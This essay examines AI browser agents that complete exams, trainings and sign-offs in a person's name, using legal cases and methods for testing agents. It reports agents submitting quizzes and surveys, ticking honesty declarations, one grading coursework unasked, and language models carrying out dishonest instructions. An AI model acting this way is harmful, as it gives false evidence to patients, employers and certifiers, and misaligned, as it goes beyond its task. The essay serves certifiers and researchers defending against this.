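# AI agents that complete exams, trainings and sign-offs meant to certify a person

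## What a certificate is meant to prove, and how delegation breaks the proof

Exams, compulsory trainings, signed declarations and approvals give people a reason to rely on someone they have not examined themselves. A hospital makes its nurses pass a yearly test in drug calculation to find out which of them can work out a dose, and patients who will never see the test depend on the result. Until recently, only a human could do such tasks, though it was not always the person being certified. Now they can be done by an AI agent, which is an AI system that acts on its own in software, for example by operating a browser under a user's login. Browsers with built-in agents "read pages, click, fill forms, and navigate across sites", as *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) puts it, often inside accounts the user has already opened. Such an agent can start the nurse's test, answer it and submit it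 under her name.

The nurse's test is a certifying task, a task meant to show that a particular person knows, has attended to or has judged something. The hospital, which sets the test and records the result, is the certifier. A relying party is anyone who acts on the certificate, such as the ward manager who draws up the rota, the patient or, perhaps later, a court. Attestations and sign-offs are also certifying tasks, though they may take only seconds. An attestation is a signed or clicked statement that something is true or has been done, such as "I have read this policy". A sign-off is a named person's approval, required before a decision, document or action may go ahead. Delegation means having another person or an AI agent do all or part of a certifying task in one's own name.

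### Four things a certificate can vouch for

An exam is evidence of competence. In a driving theory test, for example, the examiner cares about the answers only as a sign of what the candidate can do afterwards on the road.

A training or attendance record is evidence that someone was exposed to the material, or at best that they paid attention to it. If an office worker finishes the annual fire-safety video, the record shows that she had the video in front of her, but it doesn't establish that she could lead colleagues out of a burning building.

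A review or approval is evidence that someone has judged the work. When a structural engineer approves a drawing, the builder relies on her having examined that drawing and found it sound. Her general competence isn't enough, because even a competent engineer can approve a drawing without opening the file.

A sworn or clicked statement is evidence that what it says is true, as when a board member declares that she has no conflict of interest. If an agent ticks the box for her, the declaration may still be true, but nobody who knows the facts has vouched for it. An agent that ticks "I have read this policy" for someone who hasn't read it makes a false statement.

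Signatures on real documents can mean different things. The US drug regulator's rule on electronic signatures (FDA, 2024) therefore requires each signed record to state the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". The distinction matters when an agent handles the paperwork, because a manager can accept responsibility for a batch record she has not read, but she cannot truthfully say she reviewed it.

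One act of delegation can also make two certificates false. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that a New York broker certified to the state that he had personally completed the continuing education needed to renew his insurance licence. According to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, another person had completed it, so both the attendance record and his statement were false. He accepted a one-month suspension and a $5,000 fine without admitting or denying the findings. The broker made the statement himself, but an agent working through a course may answer the honesty declaration before its user knows it exists. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found something similar when it tested browser agents on online surveys. Whenever Perplexity's agent reached a question about AI use, it picked the candid answer itself, declining to promise not to use AI.

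### From the account to the person

What a certifier usually holds is an entry in a database. To get from there to a decision about a human being, the relying party has to accept a chain of statements, each resting on the one before:

1. This account finished the task.
2. This person did the task.
3. This person knows the material, paid attention, made the judgement or stands behind the statement.
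4. Others may rely on her.

When an agent can do the work, a record that an account completed an exam, training or sign-off no longer shows that the account's owner did it. That inference was always weaker than it looked, because it rests on a login. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Glossary*, defines authentication as a process in which someone proves "possession and control" of the password, key or device bound to an account. This shows who holds the credentials, but not who, or what, does the work after login.

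Stronger identity checks alone don't close this gap. A face scan at login may well stop a hired impersonator, but an account owner who uses an agent passes it honestly and then lets the agent do the work. Repeating the scan halfway through confirms that she is still in the room, but not that she is doing the work herself.

US regulators had begun to recognize this problem in distance education before agents existed. Accreditors must require colleges to establish that the student who registers for an online course is "the same student who academically engages" in it. WCET's *Student Identity Verification* recounts that the regulation used to list a secure login as one example of how to comply, but the Department of Education removed the examples in 2020 because it worried that some colleges provided a login and did nothing more. The Higher Learning Commission, an accreditor, still lists secure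 login credentials as a method colleges may use in its policy, *Institutional Practices for Verification of Student Identity and Protection of Student Privacy*. A login alone is evidence of who registered, but it is almost no evidence of who engages in the course.

The later steps also have weaknesses. People pass exams by luck, sit through trainings without paying attention, and forget what they learned. Certifiers have standard remedies for these problems, such as harder questions or a quiz after the video. These remedies all strengthen the step from doing the task to knowing the material, and they assume that the person did the task.

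### What a pass is worth

Suppose 1,000 candidates sit an exam and 600 of them are competent. The exam passes 90% of the competent candidates and 20% of the rest, so 540 competent candidates pass along with 80 others. An employer who picks a certificate holder at random then has an 87% chance (540 out of 620) of getting a competent one, compared with 60% if she picked from all the candidates.

If half of the 400 incompetent candidates use an agent that passes 95% of the time, 190 of those 200 will pass. The other 200 take the exam themselves, and 40 pass.

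| Who uses an agent | Competent candidates who pass | Others who pass | Competent share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 540 | 80 | 87% |
| Half of the incompetent | 540 | 230 | 70% |
| All of the incompetent, none of the competent | 540 | 380 | 59% |
| Everyone | 570 | 380 | 60% |

If everyone uses the agent, 60% of those who pass are competent, the same share as before the exam, so a pass carries no information about competence. If only the incompetent delegate, as in the row above, a pass is very slight evidence against competence, because the agent passes more often than competent candidates who take the exam themselves.

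A pass is evidence of competence only to the extent that competent candidates pass more often than incompetent ones, and agents narrow that gap by raising the pass rate of the incompetent. Before the exam, the odds that a candidate is competent are 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by the competent candidates' pass rate divided by the incompetent candidates' pass rate. Without agents, that factor is 90/20, or 4.5. If half of the incompetent candidates delegate, their overall pass rate rises to 57.5% and the factor drops to about 1.6. If everyone delegates, the factor is exactly 1, so a pass doesn't change the odds.

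A certifier that watches only its pass rate will see it rise from 62% to 77% to 95% as delegation spreads, and could easily mistake this for better teaching. Making the exam harder hardly helps. A stricter exam might pass 80% of the competent and only 5% of the rest. Without agents it is a far better exam, since 96% of those who pass are competent. But if half of the incompetent delegate to an agent that still passes 95% of the time, only 71% of those who pass are competent, compared with 70% for the easier exam, and 60 more competent people fail.

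These numbers are invented, but something similar has happened in a real market. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models spread, employers could learn something about a worker's ability from how well the proposal was tailored to the job, since able workers put in more effort. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Once the platform offered an AI tool that wrote proposals, tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. In the economists' simulation of a market without this signal, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

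The parallel with job proposals is loose, because they have no pass mark or certifier, but it helps show who is harmed. In the simulation, workers as a group lost, while employers lost almost nothing because they paid lower wages for the weaker workers they hired. Nothing similar compensates a patient whose nurse can't calculate a dose. Honest people lose in both settings, because those who can't tell delegated work from a person's own trust all of it less. Anna Mills, who teaches English at the College of Marin in California, told 404 Media for *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* that if online degree courses lose their credibility, the damage falls on students with jobs and families who can't come to a classroom.

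### Earlier substitutes

People delegated certifying tasks long before software could do them. Universities call it contract cheating when a third party, paid or unpaid, produces work that a student submits as her own. Essay mills sell such work by the piece. In England, the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* made it a crime to provide this service "in commercial circumstances".

Employees have also had other people, usually subordinates, do their training for them. FINRA suspended 63 brokers and banned four in a single case of cheating on continuing education, according to Financial Planning's *63 brokers suspended, 4 banned in CE cheating scheme*. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Suspends a Top Advisor for Cheating on CE Coursework* (2019) describes an earlier case in which a broker who managed about $2.4 billion had two staff members take his courses for almost four years. In the US Army, soldiers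 took courses for each other without payment. In *Lying to Ourselves*, by Wong and Gerras (2015), a captain recalls squads of nine choosing "the smartest dude" to take an online course nine times so that each man had a certificate. Lack of time could be a motive, since an earlier Army study had counted 297 days of mandatory training to fit into 256 available days.

Click-through scripts, small programs that press "next" until a course ends, are cheap and need no helper. But a script written for one course tends to fail on another, and it cannot answer a question that requires thought.

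Agents are as convenient as scripts but can handle a wider range of tasks. Mills noted in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* that one capable agent came with a $20 monthly subscription and another was free for students. An essay mill charges for every essay, but a subscriber pays nothing extra for each additional task. This probably matters most for short, minor tasks. Hardly anyone would pay a stranger to sit through a fifteen-minute privacy module, but someone with an agent already open in the browser can give it the module.

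Delegating the work takes one sentence. In Mills's example, a student tells the browser to log in to Canvas, a widely used course platform, and complete everything due that day. The student may never find out what the assignments were, whereas someone who buys an essay at least has to read the question to pass it on.

The range of student work that AI can complete is wide and still growing. An MIT committee concluded that AI models can credibly do almost any undergraduate assignment (Constantin, 2026, *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*). Developers have also built tools that do this work for students, first an agent named Einstein and more recently the homework app described in The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026).

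The largest change with AI agents may be that nobody else has to know about the delegation. A human substitute can refuse, gossip or slip up. *Finra suspends broker who had assistant complete his coursework* (Min, 2018) reports that the broker's firm caught him because someone in Virginia was using his login while he was in Washington State. An agent in the user's own browser, on her own laptop, creates no such mismatch. Some controls also assume that a second person must be involved. The FDA rule says that using someone else's non-biometric electronic signature must require the "collaboration of two or more individuals", wording that the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still carried in June 2026. A signature's owner who delegates to her software is only one individual.

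*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how often human accomplices refuse to cheat. Participants wrote instructions for a person or a language model to report die rolls or taxable income on their behalf, in tasks where lying could earn money. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, although refusing cost them money, while language models carried out about 60 to 95%.

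Users were also less honest themselves when they could give vague instructions. Among people who reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest, but only about 15% of those who set a machine's dial, which ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", chose full accuracy. The effect was much smaller with plain written instructions. About a quarter of users asked for cheating in the die-roll game, with no clear difference between human and machine helpers. "Do everything due today" falls between the dial and an explicit order to cheat, because following it requires dishonesty that the user never mentions.

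The sums in these games were tiny and the models, including GPT-4, are old. Newer agents do sometimes refuse on ethical grounds. *A Penny for Your Prompts* found in February 2026 that, when given a minimal prompt, Perplexity's agent completed ten surveys out of ten, Claude five and Gemini none. But a user whose agent refuses can switch to a different one, without the awkwardness a boss would face if a secretary refused.

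### Help, and doing it in her place

Not every use of AI in a certifying task is fraud. Candidates have always had help, such as calculators, dictionaries and explanations from colleagues. English law largely lets whoever sets the assignment decide what help is allowed. The *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* defines a cheating service as one whose product "could not reasonably be considered to have been completed personally by the student". Work still counts as completed "personally" if the student had assistance that the requirement permits, even if that assistance would otherwise disqualify the work. Candidates therefore have to guess what is allowed when a certifier has never said what it permits.

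It is better to judge an agent's help by whether it did the part that the certificate is evidence of than by how much it did. Translation software lets a Polish-speaking warehouse worker follow a safety course in English, and the record still shows that she paid attention. If she used the same software in an English exam, it would be doing the work being tested. A calculator does no harm in a test of whether a nurse can read a drug chart, but it invalidates a test of whether she can do the arithmetic without one.

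Whether an agent replaces the person being certified depends on how it is used, not on the name of the product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents on five levels by the role left to the user, and treats autonomy as a design choice that can vary while capability stays the same. The same agent can therefore explain a question to a student or answer it for her. In an exam, the agent has replaced a user who only looks over its answers and presses "submit". A sign-off is harder to assess, because reviewing and approving someone else's work is the task itself. An engineer may let an agent check every load calculation on a drawing and still exercise her own judgement, provided she examines the drawing and could have rejected it. If she reads only the agent's summary and clicks "approve", she has judged the summary rather than the drawing.

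## Deciding which tasks the law requires a person to do herself

Whether an engineer may rely on an agent's summary when approving a drawing depends on the legal duty she fulfils by signing. Lawyers use "non-delegable" for two different duties. In the usual sense, she may have others perform the duty, but she remains responsible if it is breached. They also use the term for a duty of personal performance, which requires her to do the act or make the judgement herself. Handing that duty over is a breach, however well the substitute does the work.

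A hospital may use agency staff to give its patients the careful treatment it owes them, but it is still responsible if those staff are careless. Each nurse, however, must sit the hospital's drug-calculation test herself.

Confusing these duties leads to bad rules about agents. A certifier who thinks only about liability might write "You may use AI, but you remain responsible for the result". That rule works for a stock count but not for the nurse's test, where she would be responsible for a score that isn't hers and the ward still wouldn't know whether she can work out a dose. The opposite mistake is to take "non-delegable" literally and ban agents from work that the law lets others do. A school might forbid staff to use software to draw up the lifeguard rota because its duty to pupils is non-delegable, but drawing it up by hand wouldn't make the pupils any safer.

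### Answering for other people's work

The leading English case on liability for delegated work is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury from lack of oxygen during a school swimming lesson in Basildon. The council responsible for the school did not employ the swimming teacher or the lifeguard, who were supplied by Beryl Stopford, an independent contractor trading as Direct Swimming Services. In English law people are not normally liable for an independent contractor's negligence, so the High Court struck out the claim that the council owed the girl a non-delegable duty, and the Court of Appeal agreed by a majority. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed, without deciding whether anyone had been negligent.

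Lord Sumption's judgment distinguishes the duty from the work. An ordinary duty of care requires a person to be careful in what she does herself, and a non-delegable duty also requires her to see that whoever does the work is careful. The work itself "may well be delegable, and usually is". Lord Sumption quoted a 1938 case in which Lord Macmillan went further about one non-delegable duty, saying that an employer without the technical knowledge to keep a workplace safe *must* act through somebody who has it.

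Leaving aside older cases about highways and hazardous work, Lord Sumption listed five features that mark out these duties:

1. The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection, as patients, children, prisoners and care-home residents are.
2. The two already have a relationship that places the claimant in the defendant's custody or care, and from which a court can infer a positive duty to protect her.
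3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant performs that duty in person or through others.
4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of the duty, together with the custody or care that goes with it.
5. The third party was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

A school is liable for a contractor's carelessness only in functions that the school itself has taken on a duty to perform. If it has undertaken only to arrange something, it is liable for its own carelessness, for instance in choosing the contractor. Lord Sumption approved an earlier decision that a council was not liable for the taxi firm that drove children to school, because the council's duty was only to arrange and pay for the transport. Most certifiers' customers are adults who would not meet the vulnerability condition. But Lord Sumption also compared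 these duties to a contract, in which someone who promises careful work normally promises that it will be done carefully "by whomever he may get to do it". By that reasoning, an exam board that has contracted to mark scripts carefully would be liable for its markers' carelessness, whether they were employees or freelancers.

US law is much the same. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes Restatements of the common law that US courts often follow. Under its second Restatement of Torts, someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, but there are many exceptions. They include inherently dangerous work, as well as services that a customer accepts in the reasonable belief that the hirer is providing them. US courts have applied the second exception to emergency-room patients who assume that the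 doctor works for the hospital. The third Restatement treats this kind of liability as vicarious, meaning that the hirer is liable for the contractor's wrong, whereas Lord Sumption treated it as a breach of the hirer's own duty. The difference matters little here, because on both views hiring a contractor is not in itself wrong.

These rules fit AI agents imperfectly because they assume a third party who can be negligent, and software has no legal duties to breach. If a council let an agent draw up a faulty lifeguard rota and a pupil was injured, the pupil's lawyers would probably make the simpler argument that the council was itself careless to rely on the agent. They would not need to argue that the council had to write the rota by hand, and *Woodland* does not support that claim.

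### When delegating is itself the breach

The US Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) concerns a duty that a lawyer had to perform himself. Ray LeFlore represented a man who accused Marvel and others of infringing the copyright in his film script. The defendants pointed to documents, attached to the man's complaint, that gave them the rights. LeFlore then signed court papers alleging that they had forged his client's signatures on those documents. The trial judge found too little evidence of forgery to put to the jury. He later imposed a $100,000 penalty because the allegation had no basis in fact and LeFlore had not investigated it properly. He charged half to LeFlore and half to the firm that LeFlore had formed with Radovan Pavelic during the case. Pavelic objected that only the lawyer who signed the papers should pay.

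Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure then provided that a lawyer's signature certified that the signer had read the paper and believed, after reasonable inquiry, that it was well grounded in fact and law. The Court decided, eight to one, that a judge could punish only the individual signer. Justice Scalia's reasoning also covers who must review the paper. The signing lawyer "cannot leave it to some trusted subordinate, or to one of his partners" to be satisfied that the paper is sound, because the signature also represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment". LeFlore's signature on a paper he had not read would therefore have been false even if a partner had checked every line and found the claim sound.

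Scalia called this a "personal, nondelegable responsibility", and two years later the US Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Business Guides* for a client who signs court papers. Scalia's lawyer may not hire someone to be satisfied on her behalf, although Lord Sumption's council, whose duty is also called non-delegable, may hire a swimming teacher. A compliance officer who finds "non-delegable" in a rule therefore can't tell from the word alone whether agents may do the work.

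Justice Marshall, dissenting in *Pavelic*, thought that the majority had needlessly limited judges' discretion. He argued that a lawyer might take more care if a court could penalize both her and her firm for a mistake, and that a firm at risk of a penalty has a reason to monitor what its lawyers file. The rule-makers largely adopted his view in 1993. The rule now provides that "absent exceptional circumstances, a law firm must be held jointly responsible" for a violation by a partner, associate or employee, according to a marked-up text published by the law firm Benesch.

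The 1993 change altered who pays, but the firm still couldn't supply the lawyer's judgement for her. The amended rule no longer mentions reading. Instead, anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies its merits "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", though it is hard to imagine a reasonable inquiry that leaves the paper unread. Since 1993, a single signature has carried both kinds of duty, so the lawyer must apply her own judgement and the firm answers for her if she doesn't. A certifier can copy this arrangement. Making an employer liable for false sign-offs is a good way to encourage supervision, but it doesn't allow just anyone to do the sign-off.

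The American Bar Association applied similar reasoning to AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Lawyers may use generative AI, but they may not rely on it alone for tasks that call for professional judgement. How much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. Courts have since punished lawyers who filed AI-written papers without checking them.

### Decisions that belong to an office

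Legislatures give ministers and agency heads more decisions than one person could make, so courts have had to work out which ones the named official must make in person. The American starting point is the Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture signed an order capping the fees of businesses that bought and sold livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards. The statute let him do so only after a "full hearing". An examiner had taken the testimony, and an Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument. The businesses alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff.

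The US Supreme Court held that the order was invalid if only an assistant, and not the Secretary, had considered the evidence and arguments, and it gave the agencies the chance to prove their allegations. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear". In the order, the Secretary had claimed "careful consideration of the entire record", but the Court refused to treat this as conclusive, because an official could then satisfy the statute "by mere assertion". The same objection could apply to a ticked box labelled "I have reviewed this file".

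In its 1936 *Morgan* ruling, the US Supreme Court said that subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence. It also said that if the Secretary could lawfully delegate the whole task to an assistant, the assistant should make the order as well as conduct the hearing, so that the person who had weighed the evidence would be the one who decided. The Court left open whether the statute allowed this. Such delegation can help a busy official when the substitute is a colleague with the authority to decide, but not when it is an AI agent, which holds no office in which to make the order.

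The duty in *Morgan* is also hard to enforce. By 1938 the Secretary had testified that he had dipped into the record and read the briefs and a transcript of the argument. The US Supreme Court struck down the order because the agencies had never had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's case, but it declined to examine how the Secretary had reached his conclusions. Courts can require an official to consider a case himself but are reluctant to question him afterwards about how he did it. A certifier that requires personal judgement will therefore usually need other evidence that the person exercised it.

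British courts start from the opposite assumption. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owner of a factory requisitioned in wartime complained that a senior civil servant had made the decision instead of the commissioners named in the regulations. The Court of Appeal found this lawful. Lord Greene said that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". Under the Carltona principle, officials may decide in a minister's name, and the minister answers for them to Parliament.

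The UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) shows the limits of the principle. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. Adams tried twice to escape and was convicted both times. The legislation allowed a junior minister to *sign* such an order, but the power to make one arose only "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that the person was involved in terrorism. Nothing suggested that the Secretary of State had ever considered the case. The Court decided that he had to do so himself, so the detention was unlawful and the convictions were quashed. Parliament legislated in 2023 to validate such orders retroactively, but that legislation concerned these detentions, not the general test.

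In applying that test, Lord Kerr considered the framework of the legislation, its language, the gravity of the consequences and whether a minister could feasibly do the task personally. Courts had earlier let junior ministers decide how long life prisoners must serve before release, partly because there were so many cases (274 in 1990). That reason didn't apply to detention orders, because the Secretary of State who took office in March 1974 had personally considered every one. A certifier can also ask whether its own sign-offs are feasible for one person. If a manager must approve 400 expense claims in a morning, whoever wrote that rule can't realistically have expected her to judge each one.

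It is doubtful whether the Carltona principle extends to software. Lord Greene justified it by referring to "responsible officials", and an AI agent is not an official for whom a minister can answer in the ordinary way. Some legislatures have addressed this expressly. Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, for example, lets computer programs make decisions that count as the agency's own.

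Without such a provision, the outcome can be harsh, as in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), decided by the Federal Court of Australia. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. The officer handling his case entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest, by a set date. The officer sent the letter without reading it, and later testified that the words about interest should not have been there. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office waived only a very small part of the interest.

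All three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle everything, but Pintarich lost by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision generally requires both a conclusion reached by a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had performed the outward act but had not reached a conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. Pintarich therefore had no decision to hold the tax office to. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) recounts that the trial judge had also found no sign of the deliberation that a decision required.

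Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the expectation that a human mental process comes before a decision was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", now that departments used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. That person has still made a decision, even if it isn't the one he intended. Kerr thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown what they had sent out by citing what they had been thinking. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought the situation was "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted that, and events since 2018 have surely supported him. Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that Australia's highest court declined to hear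 a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success.

*Pintarich* is limited authority on AI agents because the officer never meant to automate a decision about interest, and the majority accepted that its description of a decision might not suit every legal question. The court also did not consider Pintarich's arguments from contract and from his reliance on the letter, because his lawyers raised them too late. But the case shows that when a body issues an approval that nobody has considered, the loss can fall on people who relied on it. Here it fell on Pintarich, and it could have fallen on his bank. To avoid this, a certifier can provide in its rules that a person who lets an agent approve an application has failed in her duty, but that it will still honour the approval towards anyone who relied on it in good faith.

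### Making a mark and making a decision

In *Adams*, one person could sign the order but another had to decide on it. The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the US Justice Department, made the same distinction for the President of the United States in a 2005 opinion on how he may sign bills. Under the Constitution, if the President approves a bill, "he shall sign it". The office concluded that once he had decided to approve a bill, he could have a subordinate affix his signature, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces signatures. But it stressed that it was not suggesting he could delegate the decision.

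Its reasoning rests on centuries of common law. In 1701 an English court held that when a man authorized someone else to endorse a bill of exchange in his name, it was the same as if he had endorsed it himself. In 1892 a Massachusetts court listed accepted ways of signing other than writing one's own name, including "by mark, by print, by stamp, or by the hand of another". The opinion advises the executive branch and does not bind courts, but its reasoning is useful outside the White House too. When a person has read a document, decided to approve it and told her agent to click the button, the agent's click alone rarely makes the approval false. But if she told the agent to approve whatever came in, she made no decision about the document, even if the system recorded the approval under her login.

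Some laws also regulate the mark. Under the EU's electronic-signature regulation, known as eIDAS, an advanced electronic signature must be uniquely linked to the signatory. She must create it with data, typically a cryptographic key, that she can use under her sole control with a high level of confidence. Only a human being can be a signatory under the regulation; companies use electronic seals instead. The regulation's preamble allows a third party to look after the signing device, provided that the signatory alone controls its use.

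An agent can therefore prepare a contract up to the point where the signatory enters her code. If she has given the agent the code so that it can sign whenever it judges best, it is hard to see how she still has sole control. The signature might keep some legal effect, because EU courts may not reject an electronic signature merely for falling short of the highest standard, but nobody should treat it as an advanced signature. The sole control requirement applies only to the key, so a director who personally enters her code on forty contracts she hasn't read still complies with it.

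### Engineers and company officers

A professional's signature often certifies that she supervised the work as well as approved it. In the United States, an engineer may generally seal a document only if she was in "responsible charge" of the work. The model law that many state licensing boards draw on defines this as "direct control and personal supervision". The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign plans that were not prepared under their direction and control.

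An engineer who thoroughly checks a finished drawing has exercised judgement, but she may not have been in responsible charge, because she didn't direct the work while others were making the choices. The same problem arises if an agent designs a footbridge overnight and she reviews it in the morning. To stay in responsible charge, she would need to set the design criteria, decide important questions such as which loads to assume, and be able to redirect the work while it is under way. She needn't do the arithmetic, since engineers have always left much of that to junior staff and, for decades, to software. State rules differ in their wording, so doubtful cases depend on the licensing board's definition.

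Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that reports to the US securities regulator to each certify its annual and quarterly reports. Each officer states that she has reviewed the report and that, based on her knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and its accounts fairly present the company's condition. The officers also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have evaluated those controls.

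Congress expected other people to do most of the work, since the controls must ensure that others in the company pass material information up to the officers. An agent could reconcile the accounts or test the controls, as those employees do, but it could not review the report for an officer. A chief executive who has read only an agent's two-page summary has not reviewed the report, and her certificate is false even if every figure in the report is right. The words "based on her knowledge" create an odd incentive, because the less she knows, the easier it is to make the statement honestly. The duty to maintain and evaluate controls partly offsets this by making her responsible for whether information reaches her. The securities regulator's rules also forbid her to have someone else sign the certificate under a power of attorney, so she has less freedom to delegate her signature than the President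 has when signing a bill.

### A procedure for sorting tasks

A certifier can classify most tasks by working out who relies on the certificate, what they rely on, and whether the rule requires an outcome, an act or a state of mind. A useful test is whether the relying party would lose anything if a substitute did the work flawlessly. If not, the rule is probably about an outcome, and liability is the right way to enforce it. Otherwise, the person being certified has to do at least part of the task herself.

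| What the rule requires | Typical wording | What an agent may do | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome | "ensure that", "provide", "maintain" | All the work, if the person or body that owes the duty accepts liability | A bad result or careless work |
| An act | "attend", "supervise", "sign in her own name" | Prepare for the act and assist with it | Someone or something else performs the act |
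| A state of mind | "has read", "is satisfied", "believes", "knows" | Gather, translate, check and explain | The person signs without having that state of mind |

*Carltona* shows that a rule naming an official may still let her staff decide, so the wording is only a guide. When a certificate combines several requirements, as many do, the certifier has to work out separately for each statement what the law requires her to do herself.

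An employer whose workers operate metal presses has a duty to provide a safe system of work, which is non-delegable in the *Woodland* sense. The duty requires an outcome, so the employer may hire a training company to run the safety course, or have an agent write the slides and remind workers who are late to start. But each worker has to take in the material and answer the questions herself, though she may use software to translate the slides. Her supervisor and the colleague at the next machine rely on her knowing how to stop the press, and if an agent completes the course for her, even with full marks, they have no assurance that she knows this. Delegating the course can also leave her employer exposed to liability, since an employer that knows agents are finishing its courses will struggle to argue that it took reasonable care to train anyone.

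The builder, the permit office and eventually the people who use a building all rely on the engineer's judgement that the design is sound when they rely on her seal. Where the rules require responsible charge, they also rely on her having directed the work. Flawless calculations by an agent would not replace her judgement or her direction of the work, although they might well make the building safer. She can delegate calculations, drafting and clash checks, but not the choice of design assumptions or the decision to approve. The licensing board's rules on seals separately determine whether an assistant or an agent may then place the image of the seal on the file.

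A policy acknowledgement is often the worst drafted of the three, though it looks the simplest. The employee declares, "I have read and understood this policy", but the personnel department may only want to prove, in a later dispute, that she had access to it. The employer could prove that from its own delivery log without asking her to declare anything. If access is all that matters, the employer should drop the claim about reading, which many employees now make falsely. If someone's safety or money depends on her knowing the policy's contents, she has to read it herself, and the employer needs better evidence than a click that she has done so.

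## Testing whether agents can complete the task, and whether they can be kept out

Once a certifier has decided what a person must do herself, it needs to know whether an agent could do it for her. The reliable way to find out is to give agents the task and count how often they finish it. Advertisements exaggerate what agents can do, and a demonstration shows one success out of an unknown number of attempts. A refusal is weak evidence too, because an agent that declines a task now may do it after an update.

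### How an agent works inside an account

When someone logs in to a course platform, the server sends her browser a session cookie, a long code that the browser returns with every later request. The server treats any request carrying that code as hers. An agent in the same browser doesn't need her password, because the browser also sends the cookie with the agent's requests.

The agent works in a loop. Its software sends a language model the user's instruction, along with either a screenshot of the page or the page's text and a list of its buttons and boxes. The model returns an action, such as clicking "Next" or typing 14.5 into the box labelled "dose". The software carries out the action and sends the model the changed page. The loop ends when the model marks the task as complete, stops without completing it, or refuses to do it.

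Many agents read the accessibility tree, an outline of headings, labels and buttons that browsers generate for blind people's screen readers. A certifier that garbled this outline to confuse agents would also lock out blind candidates.

Some agents run on a remote computer, where the user either logs in herself or hands over her password. Others bypass the web pages and exchange data with the platform directly, using an access token, a code that the user generates in her account settings. A platform can refuse to issue tokens, and it may notice a login from an unfamiliar address. It has much less evidence to work with when the agent runs in the student's own browser. Blackboard, which makes one of the main course platforms, told its customers in *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) that agents "look identical to normal student activity" because they use the student's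 account. It added that no platform vendor could reliably detect them on its own.

### Setting agents the task

A certifier should run its test on a copy of the task that issues no real certificates, using dummy accounts with no access to anyone's records. Mills took this precaution when she tried Perplexity's browser, Comet, in a free Canvas account unconnected with her college or any student data. Comet "jumped right into completing quizzes". Agents sometimes do more than their users ask, which is a good reason to keep them away from live courses. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* repeats a second-hand report that Comet logged in to Canvas and, without being told to, began grading work and writing feedback.

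The certifier then has to define success. For a safety course, success might mean starting on the logged-in home page and obtaining a recorded pass without human help. An agent that finishes nine modules and gets stuck on the tenth fails by this definition, but the certifier should record where it stopped, since the next model may get past that page.

The test should cover agents from several makers at their default settings, including any that candidates can get for free. For each run, the certifier records the product, the date, and the version if the maker discloses it. The instructions should be ones that a busy employee would type, such as "Complete this course for me". There is little reason to devise cleverer ones, because a plain request that works already shows that the agent can complete the task, and a list of clever requests that work could help candidates cheat if it leaked.

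The certifier can test the effect of a change to the task, such as adding a notice that forbids agents, by running two versions that differ only in that change. The certifier needs to repeat each combination of agent, instruction and version, using a fresh account each time, because the same agent may complete the task on one run and refuse it on the next. Four agents, two instructions, two versions and 20 repeats make 320 runs. Supervising them takes a lot of work, but it is feasible for a body that certifies thousands of people.

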